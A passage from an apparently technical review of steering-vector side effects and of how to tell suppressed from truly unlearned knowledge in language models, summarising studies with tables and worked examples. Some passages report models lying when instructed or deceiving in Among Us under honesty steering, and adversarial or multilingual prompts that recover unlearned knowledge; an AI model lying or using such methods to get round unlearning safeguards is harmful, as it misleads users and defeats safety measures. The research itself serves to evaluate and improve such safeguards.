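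Few of these changes are clearly damage. A user may welcome more initiative, and a model that gives minimal answers can hardly avoid giving fewer examples. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix for each model. Answers became either fuller, with more examples, explanation and initiative, or terser. In text from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern in the scores explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance, so the pattern under steering doesn't simply come from a judge that scores those behaviours alike. Twenty apparent side effects may therefore be a single change in style. Still, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

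The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. Several unrelated vectors shifted initiative by about a full point. An engineer who sees a large change in a behaviour that shifts this easily should therefore check how other vectors affect it before attributing the change to the vector being tested.

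Within the usable range, scores changed roughly in proportion to strength. Curvature was statistically detectable for some prompts, but small. Halving the strength would then halve both the target effect and the side effects, and leave their ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\Delta_{ii}} = \frac{M_{ij}}{M_{ii}}$$

about the same. This ratio describes the direction better than the raw change does. The counts above don't use it, and the vectors differ in how much they change their own targets, so the counts can't rank vectors by how well they are targeted.

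All of these figures are based on a language model's scores. A second model from another family agreed closely with it (rank correlation 0.93), but a human rater reached the preset agreement level on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The signs and relative sizes of the effects are therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of points.

### Similar directions and random directions

In tests by Ong and colleagues, the angle between two steering vectors predicted side effects poorly. The idea behind the prediction is that if the vector for brevity points in nearly the same direction as the vector for rudeness, steering towards one should also produce the other. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, but they picked that version after seeing the results.

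One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like these. In the formula $\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$ for the shift in an unrelated feature, $u$ is the direction that a later layer reads, which can differ from the direction of the vector that produces a behaviour.

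Ong and colleagues therefore used a separate reading direction for each measured behaviour. They trained a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steered one, and a linear map $W$ to predict those later activations from the earlier ones. Both used only unsteered text. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

For new vectors, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Random measurement error would have limited even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91, so this forecast misses most of the ordering. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases. For cosine similarity's own top tenth, the figure was 66% to 75%, which wasn't significantly worse. Either method could help an engineer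 choose what to test, but the tests would still be necessary.

Some engineers compare a steering vector with the model's refusal direction and treat a low cosine similarity as a sign that steering won't affect refusals. In all three models, cosine similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

As a control, Ong and colleagues steered in random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength. Scores moved by only about 0.007 points, roughly one-thirtieth of the median side effect of a real vector. This suggests that the side effects of real vectors come from their directions and not from the disturbance alone, though the control covered only six entries of the matrix with one random seed, so it can't rule out rare failures.

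A steering direction can have few side effects without being meaningful. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions. Steering along a random vector therefore barely affects unrelated abilities, but it barely affects the target either, much like the heuristic edits that Wang and Veitch made to random attention heads.

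### Entanglement across safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including reasoning, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured entanglement as the typical size of the change everywhere else. With $y_d$ and $y_d'$ for the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and $n$ datasets outside the target,

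$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{d} (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. If two of four scores change, one by +10 points and one by −10, $E$ is 7.1 points, and it is also 7.1 if both fall by 10. An engineer who wants to know about damage can split the sum into falls and rises:

$$E^2 = E_{\text{harmful}}^2 + E_{\text{beneficial}}^2$$

In the first case the harmful and beneficial parts are both 5 points, and in the second the harmful part is 7.1 points and the beneficial part is 0. Splitting the changes this way requires judging which ones are harmful. It doesn't work for the dataset on political views, where a shift to the left or right is neither harmful nor beneficial in itself.

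Whichever behaviour Siu and colleagues steered, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average. Scores for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement changed by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by up to about 5 in the other two models. Steering can therefore change safety behaviour while capability scores stay stable.

The same intervention also had different side effects in different models. Removing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much more willing to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral judgement, but barely affected either in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against one kind of hallucination shifted Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

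To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, by entanglement. These are the ratios for removing refusal:

| Method | Source of the direction | How it changes activations | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Difference of means | Sets the component along the direction to a reference value, in one layer | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
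| DIM | Difference of means | Removes that component, in all layers | Not given | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| CAA | Difference of means, from multiple-choice prompts | Adds the vector after the instruction | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| PCA | Direction of greatest variation | Adds the vector at all tokens | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| LAT | Direction of greatest variation among random differences | Adds vectors in several layers | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |

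Three of the methods start from a difference of means, yet their ratios range from 0 to nearly 10. The choice of prompts and how the direction is applied evidently matter a lot.

A high ratio can also come from an intervention that does very little. For reducing bias, LAT had ratios of 7.05 on Gemma and 8.37 on Qwen, although no method achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement. ACE had a similar ratio of 9.68 on Qwen, but it achieved over half of the possible change in refusal, so it must have shifted other scores by at least 5 points.

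PCA and CAA both made Llama state substantially fewer unsupported facts. CAA also made it contradict a supplied text more often, but this increase can't be an unavoidable consequence of stating fewer unsupported facts, because PCA reduced such contradictions.

### Steering only where it is needed

Conditional steering applies the vector only to inputs that seem to need it. In the version Siu and colleagues tested, a gate compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector and switches steering on if they are similar enough. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without any safeguard, and entanglement stayed close to that of a cautious setting. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions looked too much like the ordinary prompts used to calibrate the gate, so the gate often switched steering on when it shouldn't have.

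Herbster and colleagues made the decision for each token. They trained a classifier on honest and dishonest answers, which gave them both a direction $v$ and a boundary $m$. A token's position along the direction is $\rho = h \cdot v$, and tokens below $m$ count as dishonest. They compared three rules:

- The fixed rule adds the same vector to every token.
- The target rule moves every token below $m$ to a fixed point $s$ on the honest side, a distance of $s - \rho$.
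- The mirror rule moves every token below $m$ by $2\alpha(m - \rho)$, which reflects it across the boundary when $\alpha = 1$.

Take a boundary at 0, a target point of 5 and $\alpha = 1$, and choose the fixed vector so that all three rules move a clearly dishonest token equally far. In this invented example, they differ in how far they move the others:

| Token | Position | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
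|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dishonest | −5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neutral | −0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Honest | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With Llama-3.3-70B, all three rules used the same honesty direction in the same layer. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

| Rule | Honesty when told to lie | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
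| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | About 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The target rule lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than steering every token did. Herbster and colleagues attribute the drop to neutral tokens. On Llama, text such as exam questions fell below or close to the boundary, so the rule pushed it far towards honesty although it contained nothing dishonest. The drop came from both when the rule acted and how far it moved those tokens. The mirror rule uses the same boundary and so also acts on neutral tokens, but it moves those near the boundary only slightly, and it lowered the score by about 3 points.

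The mirror rule also had a smaller effect on honesty when the model was told to lie, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. On MASK, it came within 2 points of the fixed rule while preserving about 10 more points on MMLU. Both rules used the same direction, so the direction can't explain the MMLU gap. An engineer who had tried only the target rule might have concluded that honesty and factual knowledge share a direction in this model.

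Unnoticed damage can also be mistaken for the intended effect. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game that impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% under the target rule and to 80% under the mirror rule. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty and say that neither rule measurably reduces capability, but the target rule's MMLU result on the same model contradicts the claim about capability. Some impostors under the target rule may have lost because they played worse, so the mirror rule's 80% is better evidence that honesty made impostors lose.

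### Control against fluency

AxBench shows how loosely the ability to detect a concept is connected to the ability to control it. The table gives averages over two models and two layers in each. Detection is the probability that a method scores a text with the concept above a text without it. The steering score combines concept, instruction-following and fluency in a harmonic mean from 0 to 2:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
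|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe matched the difference of means at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its direction is good for steering. Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each method and concept, so excessive strength alone doesn't explain the low steering scores.

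AxBench's poor steering results for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect which directions the test used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected autoencoder features by matching them to tags people had put on forum posts and by scoring their influence on the output. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but still trailed prompting. Poorly chosen or mislabelled features had made the autoencoders look worse at steering in the original test than they were.

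Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of making four models mention a topic, plotting coherence against success. One was the logit lens, which uses the model's output matrix to translate an activation into scores for words. They adapted it to run in reverse. On simple topics, it did better than probes, autoencoders and ordinary steering vectors. It succeeded about half the time when coherence stayed close to normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better trade-off between coherence and success than any of these methods.

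Every method produced repetitive text when the steering was too strong, but the repeated words differed. A model steered towards yoga repeated "yoga" with the logit lens and "initially" with an ordinary steering vector. This fits the suspicion that the vector contained more than its topic, although one example isn't enough to establish it.

### Working back from the pattern

When fluency and instruction-following fall together and the text starts to repeat itself, the first thing to check is whether the steering is too strong. The engineer can lower the strength and see whether the damage shrinks faster than the target effect. If it does, the earlier damage came from steering too strongly and is little evidence about whether the direction targets the right mechanism.

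A side effect that appears at the lowest useful strength and grows in step with the target effect has a different origin. Prompting helps to identify it. If a model also gives fewer examples when a user asks it to be brief, the loss of examples is probably part of being brief. If the change appears only under steering, the engineer can build a second vector from new prompt pairs that hold the unwanted feature constant. If the side effect then disappears, it came from the first set of prompts. If it persists across several sets, that suggests the two behaviours are entangled in the model itself, at least in that layer.

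Steering can hurt a model's performance on inputs where the target behaviour never arises. For example, honesty steering might make a model worse at exam questions. Such damage is a reason to check when the steering is applied and to which tokens. If restricting the steering removes the damage without weakening the target effect, the steering direction can be kept.

The same steering method can have its intended effect in one model and mainly side effects in another. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper on social bias, Raedler, Li and colleagues found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. They hypothesise that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions and so entangles more behaviours.

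They also warn that aggregate scores can hide whether steering reduced the stereotyped answers or only the unrelated ones. Suppose a model gives an unbiased answer a probability of 0.50, a stereotyped answer 0.30 and an unrelated one 0.20. If steering eliminates only the unrelated answer and the others grow in proportion, the unbiased answer rises to 0.625, which looks like success, but the stereotyped answer also rises, to 0.375. The engineer has to measure each kind of output separately, and in the fine-tuned model that people will use.

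If steering changes only the target behaviour, the engineer should first confirm that the change is larger than a random direction of the same length produces. Even a vector that passes this test and has few side effects may not act through the mechanism the model normally uses to produce the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues found that edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those made with the logit lens, even when both made the model mention the intended topic.

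## Interventions that do no visible damage

Suppose an engineer edits a model to remove the fact that a particular athlete plays basketball. The model stops giving that answer, still gives the right sport for other basketball players, and scores as well as before on MMLU. The engineer may still have missed the mechanism. The edit could have suppressed the fact near the output and left it in the weights, or worked through a pathway that the model never used for this fact. The tests could also have been too narrow, for instance because they used only one phrasing of the question.

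### Suppression and removal

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three degrees of forgetting. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the targeted knowledge in response to ordinary prompts, but its weights may still contain it. In representation-level attenuation, the model's activations also carry less of it. In true forgetting, neither the outputs nor the activations contain anything that comes from the removed data. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

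An invented example shows why suppression can look so clean. Let a late neuron output

$$\max(0,\ s + b)$$

where $s$ is 4 for basketball players and 1 for other athletes, and the bias $b$ is −2. The neuron outputs 2 for basketball players and 0 for everyone else. Lowering $b$ to −5 silences it completely, and the model stops saying "basketball". But $s$ still separates the two groups, and resetting $b$ brings the answer back. The engineer changed only one number, so abilities that don't use this neuron are unaffected.

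*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports that some small networks kept a useful score for a suppressed feature below the neuron's threshold. Restoring one bias from a saved earlier version of the network partly exposed that score, but this could fail if the internal representation had also been free to change. The paper leaves open whether unlearning in large language models works the same way.

### Concept vectors

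Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for suppression in two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 2 and OLMo. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, consists of value vectors (the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream) that each carry a recognisable concept. They found these vectors in three steps:

1. Multiply each value vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token, and list the 200 tokens with the highest scores. For a Harry Potter vector, the list includes "Harry" and "wand".
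2. Discard 30% of the vectors in each layer by their average score, have GPT-4 rate how clearly the other lists express a concept, and check the best ones by hand.
3. Add random noise to each remaining vector. Keep it only if the model's answers about that concept change a lot and its answers about other concepts stay similar.

Each model has 352,256 value vectors, and 285 passed across the two models. Hong and colleagues then made the models unlearn each concept with existing methods and checked what had happened to its vector. They also tried an oracle called Needle, which damages the vector directly. These are some of the results for LLaMA:

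| Method | Similarity of the vector to the original | Overlap of its top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

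The last two columns compare the model's answers with its original ones, where 1 means identical wording. Gradient Difference, DPO and RMU changed the answers drastically and did a lot of damage to other concepts, but left the vectors almost untouched. MEMIT altered the vectors more, removed more of the target concept and did less damage, which fits the idea that targeting the mechanism better brings fewer side effects.

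Needle's low damage is weaker evidence for that idea, because the third selection step admits only vectors that can be damaged without much effect on other concepts. Needle also removed less of the target than the other methods, presumably because other weights carry part of each concept. The choice of vector does matter, since damaging a random concept vector left answers about the target almost unchanged.

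The fine-tuning methods leave a concept's vector in place and seem to suppress the concept by lowering the activation that scales the vector. For ten selected concepts, the average activation on relevant questions was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after Gradient Difference and 1.42 after DPO. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the activation again, in one case to 2.92 in the DPO model, which is higher than the original model's average on ordinary questions.

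Hong and colleagues also varied the strength of each method on the same ten concepts. When Needle preserved 0.7 to 0.8 of the answers about other concepts, adversarial prompts recovered at most 0.05 of the target answers on LLaMA. With the fine-tuning methods, they recovered much more at the same level of preservation. These ten vectors hold an unusually large share of the knowledge about their concepts, so the result may not carry over to knowledge spread more widely through the model. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the existing methods may have removed relevant knowledge from weights outside the benchmark.

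A value vector can encode more than one concept, so damaging the whole vector to erase one concept can harm the others. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues therefore split MLP vectors into interpretable features and edit only the directions that encode the target concept.

### Pathways the model did not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can have exactly the intended effect and still bypass the model's normal mechanism. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

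$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Now run the network on 1, but replace the part of $h$ that lies along some direction $v$ of length one with its value on the input 5:

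$$h \rightarrow h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Here $h'$ is $(5, 0, 5)$. The result depends on the direction:

| Direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the difference in the disconnected unit pushes the dormant unit away from zero, which changes the output. The third unit still holds the old value. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the direction carries the input, although the network never uses the direction that way.

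MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that tells the model which of two names comes first, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each replacement removed:

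| What they replaced | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction depended heavily on its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction had no such problem. A similar search in the MLP succeeded even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the success of such a search can't show that the MLP learned anything about the task.

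### The link to ROME

ROME writes a fact into an MLP by adding a rank-one matrix to its output weights, which means the product of a column vector $a$ and a row vector $b^\top$:

$$W' = W + a b^\top$$

For an activation $x$, a ROME edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. Replacing the part of $x$ along $v$ adds a multiple of $Wv$, so both interventions add a fixed vector scaled by a number computed from the activation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the interventions barely raised the probability of the new answer.

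ROME can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between causal tracing results and edit success. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

The same derivation shows that, of all the rank-one edits that produce the required output for the subject, ROME makes the one that adds the least variance to the layer's output on typical activations. This limits disturbance in whichever layer the engineer chooses, so a lack of visible side effects after ROME is partly due to the method.

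### Objections to the illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, removing that part from the third unit's direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Intervening along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the only direction that everyone agrees is right would fail the test.

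The figure of 1.8 comes from not rescaling the remainder to length one. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, but it also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because the network has only one output and both remainders point the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction scores 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. The test can't separate the two in this network, so the objection holds for the toy example. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the test clearly separated the two learned directions.

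Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect, because the MLP direction changed the model's actual choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half the preference is significant. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts came from a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work on others. Geiger, a co-author of Wu's, is also an author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which says that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

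Engineers can use the result without settling the terminology. If changing one direction in an MLP's activation has the intended effect but replacing the whole activation does nothing, a localization claim about that direction needs more evidence. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries the combined output of all earlier layers to later ones, and testing more than the final output.

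### Fact lookup and attribute extraction

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) makes the strongest case that a better target brings fewer side effects and a deeper change. It divides the recall of a fact into two stages. In the first, fact lookup, MLP layers add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. In the second, attribute extraction, later components pick out the requested information and turn it into an answer.

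They expected localization methods that measure only a component's effect on the output, such as causal tracing, to favour the extraction stage. An edit there would look precise but leave the knowledge in the model, where a differently worded question could still elicit it.

"Mechanistic Unlearning" located fact lookup for 1,567 athletes by training a probe in each layer to predict the athlete's sport, then choosing the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so for that dataset the paper first identified the components that directly affect the answer's score, then chose the MLPs that influence the score through those components.

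Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with terms in the loss to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction. The locations from fact lookup, output tracing and random selection had equal numbers of parameters. These are the accuracies after unlearning the sport of every basketball player:

| Location | Forgotten facts, original format | Other facts | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
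|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching, a faster approximation of tracing | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The edit at the location chosen by attribution patching would pass most ordinary tests. It removed every answer in the original format, kept all the other facts and barely lowered the MMLU score. But when the question was multiple-choice, the model still chose the right sport for three quarters of the players. Editing the fact lookup location had similar side effects but affected the target facts much more deeply, so side effects alone wouldn't have distinguished the two locations.

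The low multiple-choice score for fact lookup needs careful interpretation, because guessing among the four sports would give 25%. The model had unlearned basketball for every basketball player, so it may have just learned to avoid that answer. Another task rules out this shortcut by assigning 16 or 64 athletes a false sport chosen from the other two in the dataset. Fact lookup did best there too, giving the new answer in multiple-choice format with accuracy more than 40% above that of causal tracing and of editing the whole model.

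On CounterFact, targeting fact lookup again gave the best results on multiple-choice questions, and targeting the other locations caused slightly more errors on neighbouring facts. When Guo and colleagues instead switched off the same number of individual weights at each location, targeting fact lookup was still more robust to the multiple-choice format. For CounterFact, however, MMLU results differed little between locations, and there were no significant results for neighbouring facts. The evidence that targeting fact lookup produces deeper change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes fewer side effects.

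### Probes and relearning after the edit

In the task with false sports, Guo and colleagues also tested whether probes could recover the true sport from the edited models. They trained the probes on unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits based on output tracing, the probes still recovered the true sport with nearly 100% accuracy in some early layers. After edits based on fact lookup, they recovered it least often, and their predictions shifted steadily towards the new answer in later layers.

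They then ran a relearning test, briefly retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. One athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so correct answers about the second half suggest that the knowledge survived the edit. Models edited at the locations from causal tracing answered up to 63% correctly, and those edited at fact lookup about 20%. Guessing among three sports would score about 33%, so the fact-lookup result gives no sign of surviving knowledge.

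Several features of the study make it hard to credit these advantages to fact lookup alone:

- In the relearning test, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model were competitive with fact lookup. The test shows that output tracing is a poor choice more clearly than it shows that fact lookup is a special one.
- The random components in the table had hardly forgotten anything. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused those settings elsewhere, so this control doesn't compare damage at equal target effect.
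- Changing a late layer can't alter the activations in earlier layers. An edit to late components will therefore fail the early-layer probes by construction, although the knowledge those probes detect really is still there.
- For athletes, fact lookup consists of all the MLPs in a band of early layers. The study doesn't separate the function of those MLPs from their depth.

The proposed explanation also fits attribution patching better than causal tracing, though both are kinds of output tracing. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the fact-lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, so it didn't favour extraction in that case.

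### New formats and required consequences

Asking questions in a new format is a good first check because it requires no access to the model's internals. The new questions should differ from the training format in more than wording. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives an example with the invented authors from TOFU. After standard unlearning, a model seldom answered a question about an author's full name. But when it was given the start of the answer, up to the name, it usually completed the sentence correctly, with a leakage score of about 0.9, so unlearning had mainly suppressed the form of the sentence.

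Steering a model in other languages can also reveal knowledge it has supposedly unlearned. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning to get a steering vector for each layer that captures the suppression. Vectors from English questions recovered such knowledge in other languages, and vectors from Chinese questions worked similarly. The researchers tuned the steering strength to recover as much as possible, so the results describe the worst case rather than what an ordinary user would see.

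The engineer can also ask questions whose answers should change as a consequence of the edit, as RippleEdits does. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact was removed, since the edit may have damaged the model's ability to answer for some other reason. To check for this, the engineer should include questions that need the same reasoning but don't involve the forgotten fact.

### Probes for remaining knowledge

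A probe can reveal knowledge that no prompt brings out. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how well activations reveal whether a text belonged to the forget set. Let $Y$ be the answer, yes or no, and $U$ the unlearned model's activations. They split the information that $U$ carries about $Y$ into two parts:

$$I(Y;U) = I_{\text{shared}} + I_{\text{new}}$$

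The shared part is also present in the original model's activations, and they call it residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one probe on each model and require the two to agree. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU:

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
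| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The retrained model controls for differences in topic or style between the forgotten texts and the others, because a probe that relied on those differences should succeed on the retrained model too. SimNPO and RMU had almost the same forget quality, which depends on the model's outputs, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much residual knowledge. Across models, residual knowledge correlated with the success of two kinds of attack that try to reverse unlearning.

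RMU shows why one internal check isn't enough. It did best in this audit, but Hong and colleagues found that RMU left their concept vectors almost unchanged, and in *Beyond Data Filtering* knowledge returned quickly after RMU. Goel and colleagues measured residual knowledge in the last hidden layer, so a method could score well by disrupting the activations without erasing the knowledge from the weights. Their probe also detects whether a text was in the forget set, which doesn't establish whether the model knows the facts in it.

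### Reading a relearning test

The relearning test measures whether a model regains knowledge faster or more completely than it could learn it from scratch. The test works only if the facts used for retraining don't reveal the facts being tested. When Guo and colleagues edited models to change every basketball player's sport to golf, all the edited models regained 100% of the original answers after retraining on half of the players. A model that relearns "basketball" for half the group can apply it to the rest, so this result doesn't show that the individual facts had survived the edit.

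The retraining test can also be too weak. On CounterFact, recovery was no more than 7% for any location, including those that did badly on multiple-choice questions. A low figure is informative only if the same retraining restores knowledge in a model known to have only suppressed it. An engineer can create this positive control by blocking the answer at the last layer. The negative control is a model that never learned the facts, and retraining it shows how much of the apparent recovery is new learning or guessing.

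Recovery may also come from relearning how to answer. If unlearning mainly suppressed a sentence pattern, as in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, retraining on other answers with that pattern could bring back the forgotten names. The model would still have contained the knowledge, but how fast it returned would depend on how closely the retraining text matched the test's format. Testing in a second format helps to separate the effect of this match from the effect of retained knowledge.

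*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that recovery tests can change which method looks best, and that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily mean better removal. Resistance to recovery doesn't prove precise targeting, since SimNPO did well in parts of LACUNA's resurfacing test despite targeting imprecisely. An edit could make knowledge hard to recover by disrupting many weights, so the engineer still has to compare its damage with the damage from edits at control locations.

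## Weighing the results in a worked case

Suppose an engineer has traced one fact in a model, that a certain athlete plays basketball, to 200 neurons and has edited those neurons to remove it. The edit works for 90% of phrasings. Accuracy on near neighbours falls by 2 points, which counts as low damage because the engineer decided before the test that any loss under 3 points would. The fact also stays forgotten in a relearning test. The engineer now wants to know the probability that the edit had the right target, meaning that these neurons belong to the mechanism the model uses to recall the sport. All the figures are invented.

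### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the target is right, divided by its probability if the target is wrong:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Multiplying the odds that the target is right by this ratio gives the new odds, and odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$. Suppose the engineer starts from even odds, and that edits cause low damage 60% of the time at right targets and 40% of the time at wrong ones. Low damage then gives

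$$1 \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5, \qquad \frac{1.5}{1 + 1.5} = 0.60$$

Suppose also that the fact stays forgotten after relearning in 70% of cases if the target is right and 20% if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so seeing the fact stay forgotten raises the odds that the target is right to $1.5 \times 3.5 = 5.25$ and the probability to 0.84.

If the edit had instead caused high damage, the ratio would have been $0.4/0.6 = 0.67$, and the probability would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40. The drop is small because entanglement makes damage common even when the edit hits the right target. If edits to the right target caused high damage only 10% of the time, the same result would have lowered the probability to 0.14.

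With the original figures, the four possible combinations of results give these probabilities that the target is right:

| | Fact stays forgotten | Fact returns |
|---|---|---|
| Low damage | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| High damage | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The relearning test matters more than the damage here. If the fact returns, the edit more likely than not had the wrong target, even if it caused no side effects, whereas an edit that lasts probably had the right target despite any damage.

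### Choosing the probabilities

The starting odds matter as much as the ratios. If the engineer's tracing method finds the right neurons only one time in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the two favourable results raise the probability to 0.37 instead of 0.84.

The engineer could estimate the ratios from models in which researchers chose the storage location in advance, as in LACUNA. This avoids using an attribution method to define the right location, which Boglioni and colleagues point out would be circular because the test would measure only agreement with that method. But frequencies from LACUNA's randomly chosen weights may not hold for a model trained normally.

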